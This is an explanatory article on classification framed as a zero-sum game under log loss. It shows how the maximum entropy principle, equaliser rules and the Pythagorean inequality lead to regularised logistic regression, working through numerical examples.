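# Classification as a Minimax Game under Log Loss

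## What is the game, and how does it differ from ordinary training?

Classification means assigning one of a fixed list of labels to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or one of ten digits to a scanned image. A probabilistic classifier outputs a probability for each label instead of a single answer. People usually train such a classifier by choosing the model from a given family that best fits a sample of labelled examples.

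One can also set the problem up as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The predictor chooses a probability for each label given the input. The adversary chooses the label distribution used to score the predictor, and tries to make that score as bad as possible. The adversary must choose from an ambiguity set (some papers say uncertainty set), which usually contains the distributions that agree with the training data in specified respects. If the predictor plays optimally and the true distribution lies in the set, the predictor's expected loss is at most a known number called the value of the game.

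### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

The predictor gives label $y$ probability $q(y\mid x)$ at input $x$. If $y$ occurs, the log loss is $-\log q(y\mid x)$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A predictor that gives "spam" a probability of 0.8 loses $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ nats if the email is spam and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ nats if it is not. *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues, 2019) describes the expected log loss as the predictor's expected "surprise" at the labels. The loss is infinite if the predictor gives probability zero to a label that then occurs, which matters a good deal when an adversary chooses the labels.

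Entropy is the smallest expected log loss that a predictor can achieve when it knows the true distribution $p$. It equals $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. If 80% of emails are spam, the entropy is $0.8\times 0.22 + 0.2\times 1.61 = 0.50$ nats. A predictor can achieve this minimum only by reporting $p$ itself. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) gives this property and analytical convenience as reasons for using log loss. When the labels depend on inputs, the smallest expected log loss is the conditional entropy, which is the entropy of the label at each input, averaged over the inputs.

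The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, is the extra expected log loss from predicting $q$ when labels follow $p$. If 80% of emails are spam and a predictor gives each email a 0.5 probability of being spam, its expected loss is 0.69 nats, of which 0.50 is entropy and 0.19 is divergence. The order of the arguments matters, since swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to 0.22. Expected log loss always splits into entropy plus divergence. Topsøe (1979) called this identity trivial but based most of the theory in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* on it.

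### Two places to put the restriction

Suppose the sample is $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n -\log q_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $\theta$ represents the model's adjustable weights. In logistic regression, for instance, $q_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the input and label together, such as "the email contains the word *invoice* and is spam". Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights.

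The restriction to a family matters because a completely free model could fit the sample perfectly by storing the answers, without learning anything about other images. Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, point out that there are $256^{784}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, for only ten digits, so nearly every image the classifier is given after training will be new.

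The game keeps the training inputs but replaces their recorded labels with the adversary's distribution $p$:

$$\min_{q}\ \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal U}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{y} p(y\mid x_i)\,\bigl[-\log q(y\mid x_i)\bigr].$$

The symbol $\mathcal U$ is the ambiguity set. The predictor first commits to a $q$, and the adversary then picks the $p$ in $\mathcal U$ that makes the average loss largest. The formula has no $\theta$, so the predictor may use any function from inputs to label probabilities, and the adversary is restricted instead.

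Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, describe the game as a reversal of ordinary training. Ordinary training limits the decision rules and evaluates them on the sample's own distribution, whereas the minimax approach allows all decision rules and evaluates them on a larger set of distributions around the sample. Behpour (2020), in *Active Learning in Video Tracking*, calls the second player's contribution an "adversarial approximation of the training data labels". The game scores the predictor against the worst-case labels that still resemble the recorded ones, rather than against the recorded labels themselves.

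The game still requires modelling assumptions. Someone has to decide in which respects the adversary must resemble the data, and that decision plays much the same role as choosing a model family. In ordinary training, we assume that some member of the family predicts well, whereas in the game we assume only that certain statistics of the sample are trustworthy. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, describe this difference as prescribing a parametric form rather than assuming one, because the formula for the predictor is derived by solving the game. For one natural choice of statistics, that formula is logistic regression.

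### What happens at the extremes

Suppose first that the adversary faces no constraint and that there are $K$ labels. If the predictor gives every label probability $1/K$, its loss is $\log K$ whichever label the adversary chooses. If the predictor does anything else at some input, at least one label has probability below $1/K$, and the adversary can raise the loss at that input above $\log K$ by putting all its weight on that label. So the optimal predictor is uniform at every input, and the value of the game is $\log K$, which is 0.69 nats for two labels and 2.30 for ten.

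A predictor that always gives every class equal probability is useless, but useful predictors can do the same on some inputs. Liu and Ziebart studied a game in which the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. Where the training distribution puts no weight, the data don't constrain the adversary, so their predictor gives every class equal probability. Logistic regression extrapolates to those inputs, often with high confidence.

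At the other extreme, the set contains only the empirical distribution, which reproduces the recorded labels, so the adversary has no choice to make. If no input occurs twice, the predictor assigns probability 1 to each recorded label and the value of the game is zero. If the same email occurs ten times in the sample, eight times as spam, the predictor assigns spam a probability of 0.8 for that email, and its average log loss on those ten copies is the entropy, 0.50 nats. In both cases the predictor memorises the sample, which a restricted model family is meant to prevent.

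| | Predictor may choose | Adversary may choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | a model from a restricted family | only the recorded labels | best fit within the family |
| Game, no constraint | any function | any label distribution | uniform answer, value $\log K$ |
| Game, empirical distribution only | any function | only the recorded labels | memorised sample |
| Game, set in between | any function | distributions that resemble the data | depends on the set |

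Memorisation also exposes a gap in every version of the formula above. The sum runs only over training inputs, so the answers at other inputs don't affect it. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge this and add what they call an inductive assumption, applying the formula that solves the game at the training inputs to all other inputs.

Mazuelas and colleagues raise a related objection. Restricting the inputs to those in the sample makes learning simpler, but the resulting set of distributions cannot contain the true distribution of inputs and labels when the sample is finite. The guarantee therefore strictly covers only new labels drawn at the inputs in the sample, and extending it to new inputs takes a further argument.

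### Sets in between

Most of the literature on this game uses moment constraints. A moment constraint requires the adversary's distribution to reproduce the sample average of a chosen feature of inputs and labels. Suppose five of ten emails contain the word *invoice*, and four of those five are spam. The feature "contains *invoice* and is spam" then has an average of 0.4, which the adversary must match. It can mark any four of the five as spam, give each of the five a spam probability of 0.8, or use any other set of probabilities that adds up to four. The five emails without the word are unconstrained, so the predictor still gives the uniform answer on them unless another feature constrains them.

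*Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018) uses exact matching of this kind. A sample average is only an estimate, so other formulations let the adversary miss it by a small amount, called the slack. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) sets each feature's slack in proportion to how much the feature varies in the sample. Constraints can also come from sources other than recorded labels. In *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024), the adversary's labelling must respect bounds on class frequencies and on the accuracy of the rules used in place of human annotators.

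A KL ball instead contains every distribution whose KL divergence from an estimated, or nominal, distribution is at most some radius. With a nominal spam probability of 0.8 and a radius of 0.05 nats, the adversary may choose any spam probability from roughly 0.67 to 0.91. KL limits also appear outside classification. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026), an adversary shifts the probability that one response beats another, subject to a limit on the average KL divergence.

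### Other things called adversarial

The adversary in the log loss game changes the label probabilities and leaves the inputs fixed. It represents what a finite sample leaves uncertain about the labels, not an attacker. This differs from the setting of adversarial examples, which many readers will probably associate with the word "adversarial". There, an attacker makes a small change to the input, such as the pixels of an image, without changing the correct label. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* belongs to this line of work, which trains classifiers to withstand any perturbation below a certain size. A classifier that does well in the log loss game may still be easy to fool with altered pixels.

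The payoffs can also differ. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), the adversary edits the data to minimise a log loss computed with the two class labels swapped. This loss is not the negative of the classifier's own loss, so the two players' interests are not exactly opposed and the game is not zero-sum.

The log loss game also differs from a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces artificial data and another, the discriminator, tries to tell it from real data. The adversary in the log loss game generates no inputs, and the game's usual product is the predictor. Expected log loss is linear in $p$ and convex in $q$, so with a convex ambiguity set the game has no spurious local solutions where training could get stuck. There is no such guarantee when two neural networks are trained against each other.

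### Where the game came from

*Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) credits the log loss game to the statistician I. J. Good. One of Good's aims in *Rational Decisions* (1952) was to find a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates.

A separate line of thought began with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who promoted the maximum entropy principle from the mid-1950s. Under this principle, one should adopt the distribution with the largest entropy among all those compatible with the available information. The principle deals only with distributions, as Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) observe, so it involves no second player and no loss.

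Topsøe had supplied both in 1979 with what later became known as the code-length game. An observer chooses a code for describing the state of a system, nature chooses the distribution of the states, and the observer's loss is the average codeword length. A code that uses three binary digits for an outcome corresponds to giving that outcome probability $2^{-3}$, or one eighth, so code length is log loss measured in bits. Nature must choose a distribution consistent with what the observer knows, while the observer may use any code. The classification game has the same one-sided restriction. Topsøe showed that nature's best strategy, when it has one, is the maximum entropy distribution.

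Grünwald and Dawid extended the result from log loss to loss functions in general. They remarked that Topsøe's version still did not seem widely known after more than twenty years. They also said that they were neither advocating nor criticising the approach, and that minimax methods have their own problems.

Much of the work that turned this theory into a way of training classifiers came from Brian Ziebart's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Liu and Ziebart's paper used log loss, but two papers from the following year addressed other losses. *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Asif, Xing and colleagues, 2015) covers losses that penalise some mistakes more than others, and *Adversarial Prediction Games for Multivariate Losses* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2015) covers the scores common in information retrieval and ranking. Minimising such losses directly on a sample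 is generally intractable, so the standard approach is to replace them with a more convenient loss. Wang and colleagues proposed keeping the loss and approximating the training data instead.

That motive is weaker for log loss, because fitting a logistic regression is already an easy convex problem. There, the game gives a reason to use the logistic form and a bound on the loss. Bondugula and colleagues have since applied the minimax framework to a family of losses ranging from log loss to the error count, and have used it to train deep neural networks.

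## Why does the best defence maximise entropy?

The predictor commits first and the adversary replies, so finding the optimal prediction seems to require solving one optimisation inside another. For log loss there is a shortcut. If the ambiguity set is convex and closed, the predictor should report the distribution in the set with the largest entropy, and the value of the game is that entropy. Grünwald and Dawid give a short proof for sets defined by moment constraints, and a slightly longer argument covers other convex sets. Both are easier to follow without inputs, so suppose for now that the predictor reports a single distribution $q$ over a finite list of labels. When labels follow $p$, its expected log loss splits as before into entropy and divergence,

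$$L(p,q)=-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$.

### A floor under the predictor's loss

Imagine reversing the order of play, so that the adversary has to announce $p$ before the predictor answers. This version is easy to solve. The predictor's best answer is $p$ itself, which brings the divergence to zero and leaves a loss of $H(p)$. The adversary can foresee this, so it announces the member of the set with the largest entropy:

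$$\max_{p\in\mathcal U}\ \min_q\ L(p,q)=\max_{p\in\mathcal U} H(p).$$

In the real game the predictor goes first, which cannot lower its loss. Whatever $q$ it reports, the adversary can still play the maximum entropy distribution, so the predictor's worst-case expected loss is at least the largest entropy in the set. The theorem is true if some prediction has a worst-case expected loss equal to this bound.

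### A prediction with the same loss everywhere

Suppose the set consists of every distribution $p$ that satisfies the moment constraints $\sum_y p(y)\phi(y)=\tau$, where $\phi(y)$ is a list of features and $\tau$ their known averages. Let $q^*$ be the member with the largest entropy, and suppose it gives every label positive probability.

At a maximum, no small permitted shift of probability changes the entropy to first order. A shift $d$ is permitted if it keeps the total probability and the feature averages fixed, which means $\sum_y d(y)=0$ and $\sum_y d(y)\phi(y)=0$. It changes the entropy by $-\sum_y d(y)\log q^*(y)$. This is zero for every permitted shift only if $\log q^*$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, so

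$$q^*(y)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)}}{Z(\theta)},$$

with one weight in $\theta$ for each constraint and $Z(\theta)$ making the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call the distributions of this form an exponential family.

The predictor's loss at label $y$ is then $\log Z(\theta)-\theta\cdot\phi(y)$. Averaging over any $p$ in the set gives

$$L(p,q^*)=\log Z(\theta)-\theta\cdot\tau .$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $p$, so the predictor's expected loss is the same whichever distribution in the set the adversary chooses. Since $q^*$ is in the set, this loss is $H(q^*)$. Grünwald and Dawid call a prediction with constant expected loss across the set an equaliser rule.

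So the worst case of $q^*$ is $H(q^*)$, which is the floor. No prediction can do better, and the order of play turns out not to matter:

$$\min_q\ \max_{p\in\mathcal U}\ L(p,q)=\max_{p\in\mathcal U}\ \min_q\ L(p,q)=H(q^*).$$

Any other prediction $q$ does strictly worse, because the adversary can respond with $q^*$ and cause an expected loss of $H(q^*)+\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q)$. Both players therefore choose $q^*$ at the saddle point. The rules don't require the predictor to choose from the ambiguity set, and Grünwald and Dawid stress that this result is derived rather than assumed.

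### Three labels with a known mean

Suppose the labels are 1, 2 and 3, and the predictor knows only that their mean is 2.5. If label 1 has probability $a$, then label 2 must have probability $0.5-2a$ and label 3 must have probability $0.5+a$. The adversary can choose any $a$ from 0 to 0.25, so its set of distributions is the line segment from $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.25, 0, 0.75)$.

The only feature is the label itself, so $q^*(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta y}$. Writing $r=e^\theta$, the three probabilities are in the ratio $1:r:r^2$, and the mean is 2.5 when $r^2-r-3=0$. The positive solution is $r=2.303$, which gives $\theta=0.834$ and

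$$q^*=(0.116,\ 0.268,\ 0.616),\qquad H(q^*)=0.901\text{ nats}.$$

The predictor loses 2.15 nats on label 1, 1.32 on label 2 and 0.48 on label 3. These losses fall in equal steps of 0.834, so the expected loss depends only on the mean label, which the adversary can't change. If the adversary plays $(0.25, 0, 0.75)$, for example, the expected loss is $0.25\times 2.15+0.75\times 0.48=0.90$.

| Adversary plays | Entropy | Loss of $q^*$ | Loss of predicting $(0.25,0,0.75)$ | Loss of uniform prediction |
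|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 0.693 | 0.901 | infinite | 1.099 |
| $(0.116,\ 0.268,\ 0.616)$ | 0.901 | 0.901 | infinite | 1.099 |
| $(0.25,\ 0,\ 0.75)$ | 0.562 | 0.901 | 0.562 | 1.099 |

The prediction $(0.25, 0, 0.75)$ satisfies the constraint and loses only 0.562 nats if it is the true distribution, but its worst-case loss is infinite because it gives label 2 no probability and every other distribution in the set gives it some. Giving label 2 a little probability makes the worst case finite but still large. For example, $(0.24, 0.02, 0.74)$ also has mean 2.5, and it loses 2.11 nats if the adversary plays $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$.

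The uniform prediction is also an equaliser, with a constant loss of 1.099, so a constant loss isn't enough for optimality. Any prediction proportional to $e^{\theta y}$ has a constant loss across the adversary's set. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the uniform prediction, and raising $\theta$ to 1.5 lowers the loss to 0.991. The loss is smallest at $\theta = 0.834$, the only value for which the prediction itself has mean 2.5. One can therefore find $q^*$ by minimising the loss over $\theta$, which is the dual problem, without searching the adversary's set.

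Grünwald and Dawid show that the weight is also, up to sign, the slope of the maximum entropy as a function of the known mean. Here the value of the game falls by 0.834 nats per unit as the mean rises from 2.5. If the known mean were 2.6, the value would be 0.807 nats. At a mean of 2, the constraint does not help the predictor, because the uniform distribution satisfies it. At a mean of 3, the set contains only the distribution that always produces label 3, so the value is zero. No finite weight gives that distribution, which is why the derivation above assumed that $q^*$ gives every label some probability. The theorem still holds in such extreme cases. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) states it for a finite list of outcomes and any mean constraints that at least one distribution can satisfy.

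### A strategy rather than an estimate

Grünwald argues that $q^*$ is primarily a strategy for a particular game, rather than a best guess at the true distribution. In the example, the true probability of label 2 could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the known mean gives no reason to believe that it is 0.268. The theorem provides a guarantee about expected log loss, but this guarantee doesn't cover other uses of $q^*$, such as deciding how often to prepare for label 2.

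Grünwald illustrates the point with repeated gambling. A lottery sells tickets on each outcome for one unit, and a winning ticket pays $b$ units. The gambler divides all their capital among the tickets in proportions $q$, then reinvests the payout. Over many independent rounds, the capital grows at a rate of $\log b-L(p,q)$ per round, so minimising log loss is the same as maximising long-run growth. Here $q$ is a way of dividing money and needn't describe anyone's beliefs.

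For the three labels with $b=3$, dividing the money according to $q^*$ gives a growth rate of $1.099-0.901=0.197$, or about 22% per round, whichever distribution in the set is true. If a gambler instead divides the money according to $(0.25, 0, 0.75)$, it grows faster if that distribution is true, but otherwise the gambler loses everything the first time label 2 comes up.

### Why the set must be convex

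A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Sets defined by moment constraints are always convex, since a mixture of two distributions with mean 2.5 also has mean 2.5. To see what can go wrong without convexity, suppose a coin's probability of landing heads must be either 0.1 or 0.9.

If the adversary has to announce the bias first, the predictor matches it and loses the entropy, which is 0.325 nats whether the bias is 0.1 or 0.9. If the predictor goes first, it can't match both. A prediction above one half loses more than 0.693 nats when the bias is 0.1, and a prediction below one half loses more than 0.693 nats when the bias is 0.9. The best prediction is therefore one half, which loses 0.693 nats either way. So max-min is 0.325, min-max is 0.693, and the optimal prediction isn't in the set. Maximising entropy over the set would select 0.1 or 0.9, and either prediction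 can lose 2.08 nats.

Adding the mixtures closes the gap. The predictor's worst case doesn't change, because expected loss is linear in $p$, so a mixture can never be worse than the worst of the distributions it combines. But the set now contains the fair coin, whose entropy is 0.693. Equivalently, an adversary who secretly picks one of the two biases with equal probability produces heads half the time, so no prediction can have an expected loss below 0.693 against this adversary.

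Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. If the possible biases are 0.1 and 0.2, the bias of 0.2 has the largest entropy both in the set and among all mixtures, so predicting 0.2 is optimal. *Statistical distributions and entropy considerations in gene codes* (2014) restates the general rule that the code-length game has an equilibrium exactly when adding all mixtures to the set leaves the maximum entropy unchanged.

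The equaliser argument relied on moment constraints, so other convex sets need a different proof. Farnia and Tse use one that works for many losses, and for log loss it takes only a few lines. Let $q^*$ maximise entropy over the set, take any other member $p$, and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards it:

$$p_t=(1-t)\,q^*+t\,p .$$

Convexity guarantees that $p_t$ is in the set, so $H(p_t)\le H(q^*)$. The entropy of $p_t$ is also the expected loss of predicting $p_t$ when it is true, and this splits into two parts:

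$$H(p_t)=(1-t)\,L(q^*,p_t)+t\,L(p,p_t).$$

Since $L(q^*,p_t)$ is at least $H(q^*)$, the two facts together imply $L(p,p_t)\le H(q^*)$. Now let $t$ shrink to zero. The prediction $p_t$ approaches $q^*$, and the inequality becomes

$$L(p,q^*)\le H(q^*)\quad\text{for every } p\in\mathcal U .$$

So the worst-case loss of $q^*$ again equals the lower bound. The argument also rules out infinite losses. If $q^*$ gave zero probability to a label that has positive probability under $p$, $L(p,p_t)$ would grow without limit as $t$ shrank, contradicting the bound on $L(p,p_t)$.

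The result is now an inequality, so the predictor's expected loss may be lower than the value of the game. Suppose a coin's bias can be anything from 0.1 to 0.2. The optimal prediction is 0.2 and the value is 0.500 nats, but if the bias is 0.1, the predictor's expected loss is only 0.362 nats.

It matters less whether the set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. If the bias can be anything from 0.1 up to but not including 0.2, no member has the largest entropy, because there is always another bias closer to 0.2 with higher entropy. The adversary then has no best move, but the predictor's best move is still to predict 0.2, and its worst-case loss is still 0.500 in the limit.

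A more technical difficulty is that log loss can be infinite. The basic minimax theorem in Grünwald and Dawid's paper, a variant of the one John von Neumann proved in 1928, assumes a bounded loss. They therefore prove further theorems for unbounded losses, under conditions such as smoothness of the entropy. The argument above is enough for finitely many labels, but with infinitely many one has to check these conditions. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026), which extends the game to an entropy defined for matrices, similarly assumes a set that is convex and compact (closed and bounded, in finite dimensions).

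### The Pythagorean relation

Subtracting $H(p)$ from both sides of the last inequality gives a bound on how far the optimal prediction can be from the truth:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q^*)\ \le\ H(q^*)-H(p)\quad\text{for every } p\in\mathcal U .$$

The left-hand side is the extra loss the predictor incurs by not knowing $p$. It is at most the difference between the maximum entropy and the entropy of $p$. For moment constraints the two sides are equal, so the extra loss is largest when the labels are most predictable. If the true distribution in the three-label example is $(0.25, 0, 0.75)$, a predictor that knew it would lose 0.562 nats, and the minimax prediction loses an extra $0.901-0.562=0.339$. If the true distribution is $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, the extra loss is 0.208.

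The bound also implies that every distribution in the set with nearly maximal entropy is close to $q^*$. If a distribution's entropy is within 0.02 nats of the maximum, its divergence from $q^*$ is at most 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, which uses divergence to bound differences in probability, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event then differ by at most 0.1.

For the geometric version, let $u$ be the uniform distribution over $K$ labels. Since $\mathrm{KL}(p\|u)=\log K-H(p)$, maximising entropy is the same as finding the member of the set closest to $u$, and the bound becomes

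$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q^*)+\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|u)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(p\|u).$$

With $p=(0.25,0,0.75)$ in the example, this becomes $0.339+0.197=0.536$. Imre Csiszár called this the Pythagorean property in 1975, because KL divergence behaves like squared distance here. In the triangle formed by $p$, $q^*$ and $u$, equality corresponds to a right angle at $q^*$, and strict inequality to an obtuse one.

Any reference distribution $p_0$ can replace the uniform distribution, provided that the divergences are finite. The predictor's score is then its loss minus the loss from always predicting $p_0$, and its optimal prediction is the member of the set with the smallest divergence from $p_0$. Grünwald and Dawid prove that the Pythagorean inequality and the saddle point are equivalent in this game, even when the set isn't convex.

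The inequality and the saddle point both fail for the two-bias coin. Both biases have the same entropy, so the inequality would require the divergence between them to be zero, but it is 1.76 nats.

### When the predictor sees an input

A classifier sees an input $x$ before it predicts, so the predictor now chooses a distribution $q(y\mid x)$ for each input. The adversary chooses a joint distribution of inputs and labels. If the adversary had to announce its choice first, the predictor would report the true label probabilities at every input, and its loss would be the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$.

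Farnia and Tse therefore propose a principle of maximum conditional entropy, which is to predict with the label probabilities of whichever distribution in the set has the largest conditional entropy.

In the earlier example of ten emails, the adversary's spam probabilities for the five *invoice* emails must add up to four, and the other five are unconstrained. Because entropy is concave, evening out the probabilities raises the total. The conditional entropy is therefore largest when each *invoice* email has a spam probability of 0.8 and each of the others has 0.5. These probabilities give entropies of 0.500 and 0.693 nats, so the value of the game is their average, 0.597 nats. The equaliser property also holds. If the adversary instead marks four of the *invoice* emails as certainly spam and the fifth as certainly not, the predictor's average loss on the five is still $(4\times 0.223+1.609)/5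 = 0.500$.

The mutual information between input and label is $H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, the amount by which seeing the input reduces the expected loss. If every distribution in the set has the same class frequencies, $H(Y)$ is fixed, so maximising conditional entropy minimises mutual information, and the adversary makes the inputs as uninformative about the label as the constraints permit. Amir Globerson and Naftali Tishby proposed a similar principle of minimum mutual information in 2004.

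Farnia and Tse prove two versions of their theorem for general losses. The weak version assumes that the set of distributions is convex and closed, that there are finitely many inputs and labels, and that the loss is bounded. It also assumes that the achievable combinations of losses form a closed set. Under these assumptions, an optimal prediction rule exists and is a best response to some distribution with maximal conditional entropy. The weak version doesn't guarantee that every best response is optimal.

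The strong version does guarantee this. It drops the bound on the loss, but requires a convex set of distributions, a best response to every distribution in the set, and a distribution that attains the maximum conditional entropy. It also adds an important continuity condition. If a sequence of distributions converges, the expected losses of their best responses must converge too, whichever distribution in the set we use to calculate them.

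Log loss can be infinite, so the weak version doesn't directly apply to it. The strong version does, provided that all distributions in the set have the same distribution of inputs, as Farnia and Tse note in their appendix. They also note that continuity fails for the loss that counts errors. For example, always guessing heads is a best response to a fair coin, but against an adversary who can choose the bias, it could be wrong every time.

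The condition on the inputs matters even for log loss. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss at input A and always heads at input B, and the adversary may choose how often each input occurs. Conditional entropy is largest when the adversary always picks A. B then never occurs, so any prediction at B is a best response, including certainty of tails. But if the prediction at B is certain tails, an adversary who switches to B inflicts an infinite loss. This can't happen if the inputs have fixed frequencies and all of them occur, because the best response under log loss is then unique at every input.

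Fixing the input distribution has a computational benefit as well. A joint distribution over many features has a number of entries that grows exponentially with the number of features, so a general search for the maximum is hopeless. If the inputs are simply those in the training sample, the adversary chooses only label probabilities at those inputs. With moment constraints on features $\phi(x,y)$ of input and label together, the argument about small shifts of probability then applies at each input, and gives

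$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}}{Z(\theta,x)},$$

which is the formula of logistic regression.

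## How does logistic regression come out of the game?

The formula at the end of the last section leaves the weights $\theta$ undetermined and assumes the adversary must match the sample averages exactly. Farnia and Tse allow some slack instead, as do Mazuelas and colleagues. Solving the game with slack is the same optimisation as fitting a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

Write $\tau=\frac1n\sum_i\phi(x_i,y_i)$ for the sample averages of the features. The ambiguity set is

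$$\mathcal U=\Bigl\{p:\ p(x)=\hat p(x),\quad \bigl|\mathbb E_p\,\phi_j(x,y)-\tau_j\bigr|\le\lambda_j\ \text{ for every } j\Bigr\}.$$

The first condition sets the frequency of each input $x$ to its sample frequency $\hat p(x)$. The second allows the adversary's average of feature $j$ to differ from the sample average by at most $\lambda_j$. The recorded labels meet both conditions, so the set is never empty.

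A standard choice is one feature for each pair of label and input coordinate. The feature equals the coordinate when the example has that label, and zero otherwise. For ten digits and images of 28 by 28 pixels, this gives 7,840 features. The adversary may then relabel the images in any way, as long as the images it labels as sevens have nearly the same total brightness at each pixel as the recorded sevens, and likewise for the other digits. Unless they are also used to set the slack, the recorded labels affect the game only through these totals.

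### Deriving the dual problem

The value of the game is the largest conditional entropy in the set, and the predictor should report the label probabilities that achieve it. To find them, Farnia and Tse write $w$ for the averages that the adversary actually produces and attach a Lagrange multiplier $\theta_j$ to each requirement $w_j=\mathbb E_p\phi_j$. A Lagrange multiplier is a price for breaking a constraint. At the right prices, the adversary gains nothing from being allowed to break the constraints, so one can drop them and solve

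$$\min_\theta\ \max_{p,\,w}\ \ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x_i)\bigr)+\theta\cdot\bigl(\mathbb E_p\phi-w\bigr).$$

Here $p$ ranges over all label probabilities at the training inputs, and each $w_j$ must stay within $\lambda_j$ of $\tau_j$. The maximisation now splits into one separate problem for each input and one for $w$.

At input $x_i$, the adversary maximises $H(p)+\sum_y p(y)\,\theta\cdot\phi(x_i,y)$. Let $q_\theta(y\mid x)=e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}/Z(\theta,x)$, as in logistic regression. Substituting $\theta\cdot\phi=\log q_\theta+\log Z$ turns the expression into

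$$\log Z(\theta,x_i)-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\bigr).$$

This is largest when $p=q_\theta$, which leaves $\log Z(\theta,x_i)$, the log-partition function.

For $w$, the adversary wants $\theta\cdot w$ to be as small as possible. It therefore shifts each average by the full slack, downwards if the weight is positive and upwards if it is negative. This contributes $-\theta\cdot\tau+\sum_j\lambda_j|\theta_j|$. Putting the pieces together gives

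$$\max_{p\in\mathcal U}H_p(Y\mid X)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log Z(\theta,x_i)\;-\;\theta\cdot\tau\;+\;\sum_j\lambda_j|\theta_j| .$$

The two sides are equal because entropy is concave, the constraints are linear in $p$, and at least one distribution satisfies them.

Replacing $\tau$ by its definition turns the first two terms on the right into $\frac1n\sum_i-\log q_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$, the average log loss of a logistic regression on the recorded labels. The third term is a penalty on large weights. With no slack, the penalty is zero and the result is plain logistic regression.

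None of this is new for log loss. Farnia and Tse call the result well studied, and *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) credits the link between maximum entropy and maximum likelihood to 1996 work by Adam Berger and colleagues. Mazuelas and colleagues list two special cases of their framework: plain logistic regression, where the slack is zero, and regularised logistic regression, where it is positive.

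The score $\theta\cdot\phi$ is linear in the features because the constraints are linear in $p$, not because the derivation restricted the predictor to linear scores. The exponential comes from the log loss. Bondugula and colleagues keep the same kind of constraint set but vary the loss. Their scores stay linear, but the function that turns scores into probabilities changes with the loss and takes the usual exponential form only as the loss approaches log loss.

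The right-hand side is an upper bound on the expected loss of $q_\theta$ for every $p$ in the set, even when the weights $\theta$ aren't optimal. If labels follow $p$, the expected loss is the average of $\log Z(\theta,x_i)$ minus $\theta\cdot\mathbb E_p\phi$. Since $\mathbb E_p\phi$ is within the slack of $\tau$, this is at most the penalised training loss. So stopping the solver early still gives a valid bound, though a looser one.

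Slack keeps the weights finite too. At $\theta=0$ the objective equals $\log K$, so the best weights must satisfy $\sum_j\lambda_j|\theta_j|\le\log K$. Without slack there is no such limit. If some linear score classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights brings the loss of plain logistic regression arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights attain a minimum. In the game, this is the case where the adversary can match the averages only by using the recorded labels.

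### An input and a label that usually agree

Suppose the input $x$ and the label $y$ are each $1$ or $-1$, and half of the inputs are $1$. The only feature is the product $xy$, and its sample average is 0.6, so the label equals the input in 80% of the examples.

The game's predictor gives agreement the probability

$$q_\theta(y=x)=\frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}},$$

and the average of $xy$ under this prediction is $\tanh\theta$. Without slack, $\tanh\theta$ must equal 0.6. The weight is then $\theta=\tfrac12\ln 4=0.693$, the probability of agreement is 0.8, and the value of the game is 0.500 nats.

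With a slack of 0.2, the adversary may choose any average from 0.4 to 0.8. The penalised problem is to minimise

$$\ln\bigl(e^\theta+e^{-\theta}\bigr)-0.6\,\theta+0.2\,|\theta| .$$

For positive $\theta$ the last two terms combine to $-0.4\,\theta$, so the solution is the same as for an average of 0.4. The weight falls to 0.424 and the probability of agreement to 0.7, while the value rises to 0.611 nats.

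| Slack | Adversary's average of $xy$ | Weight | Predicted $P(y=x)$ | Value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.424 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
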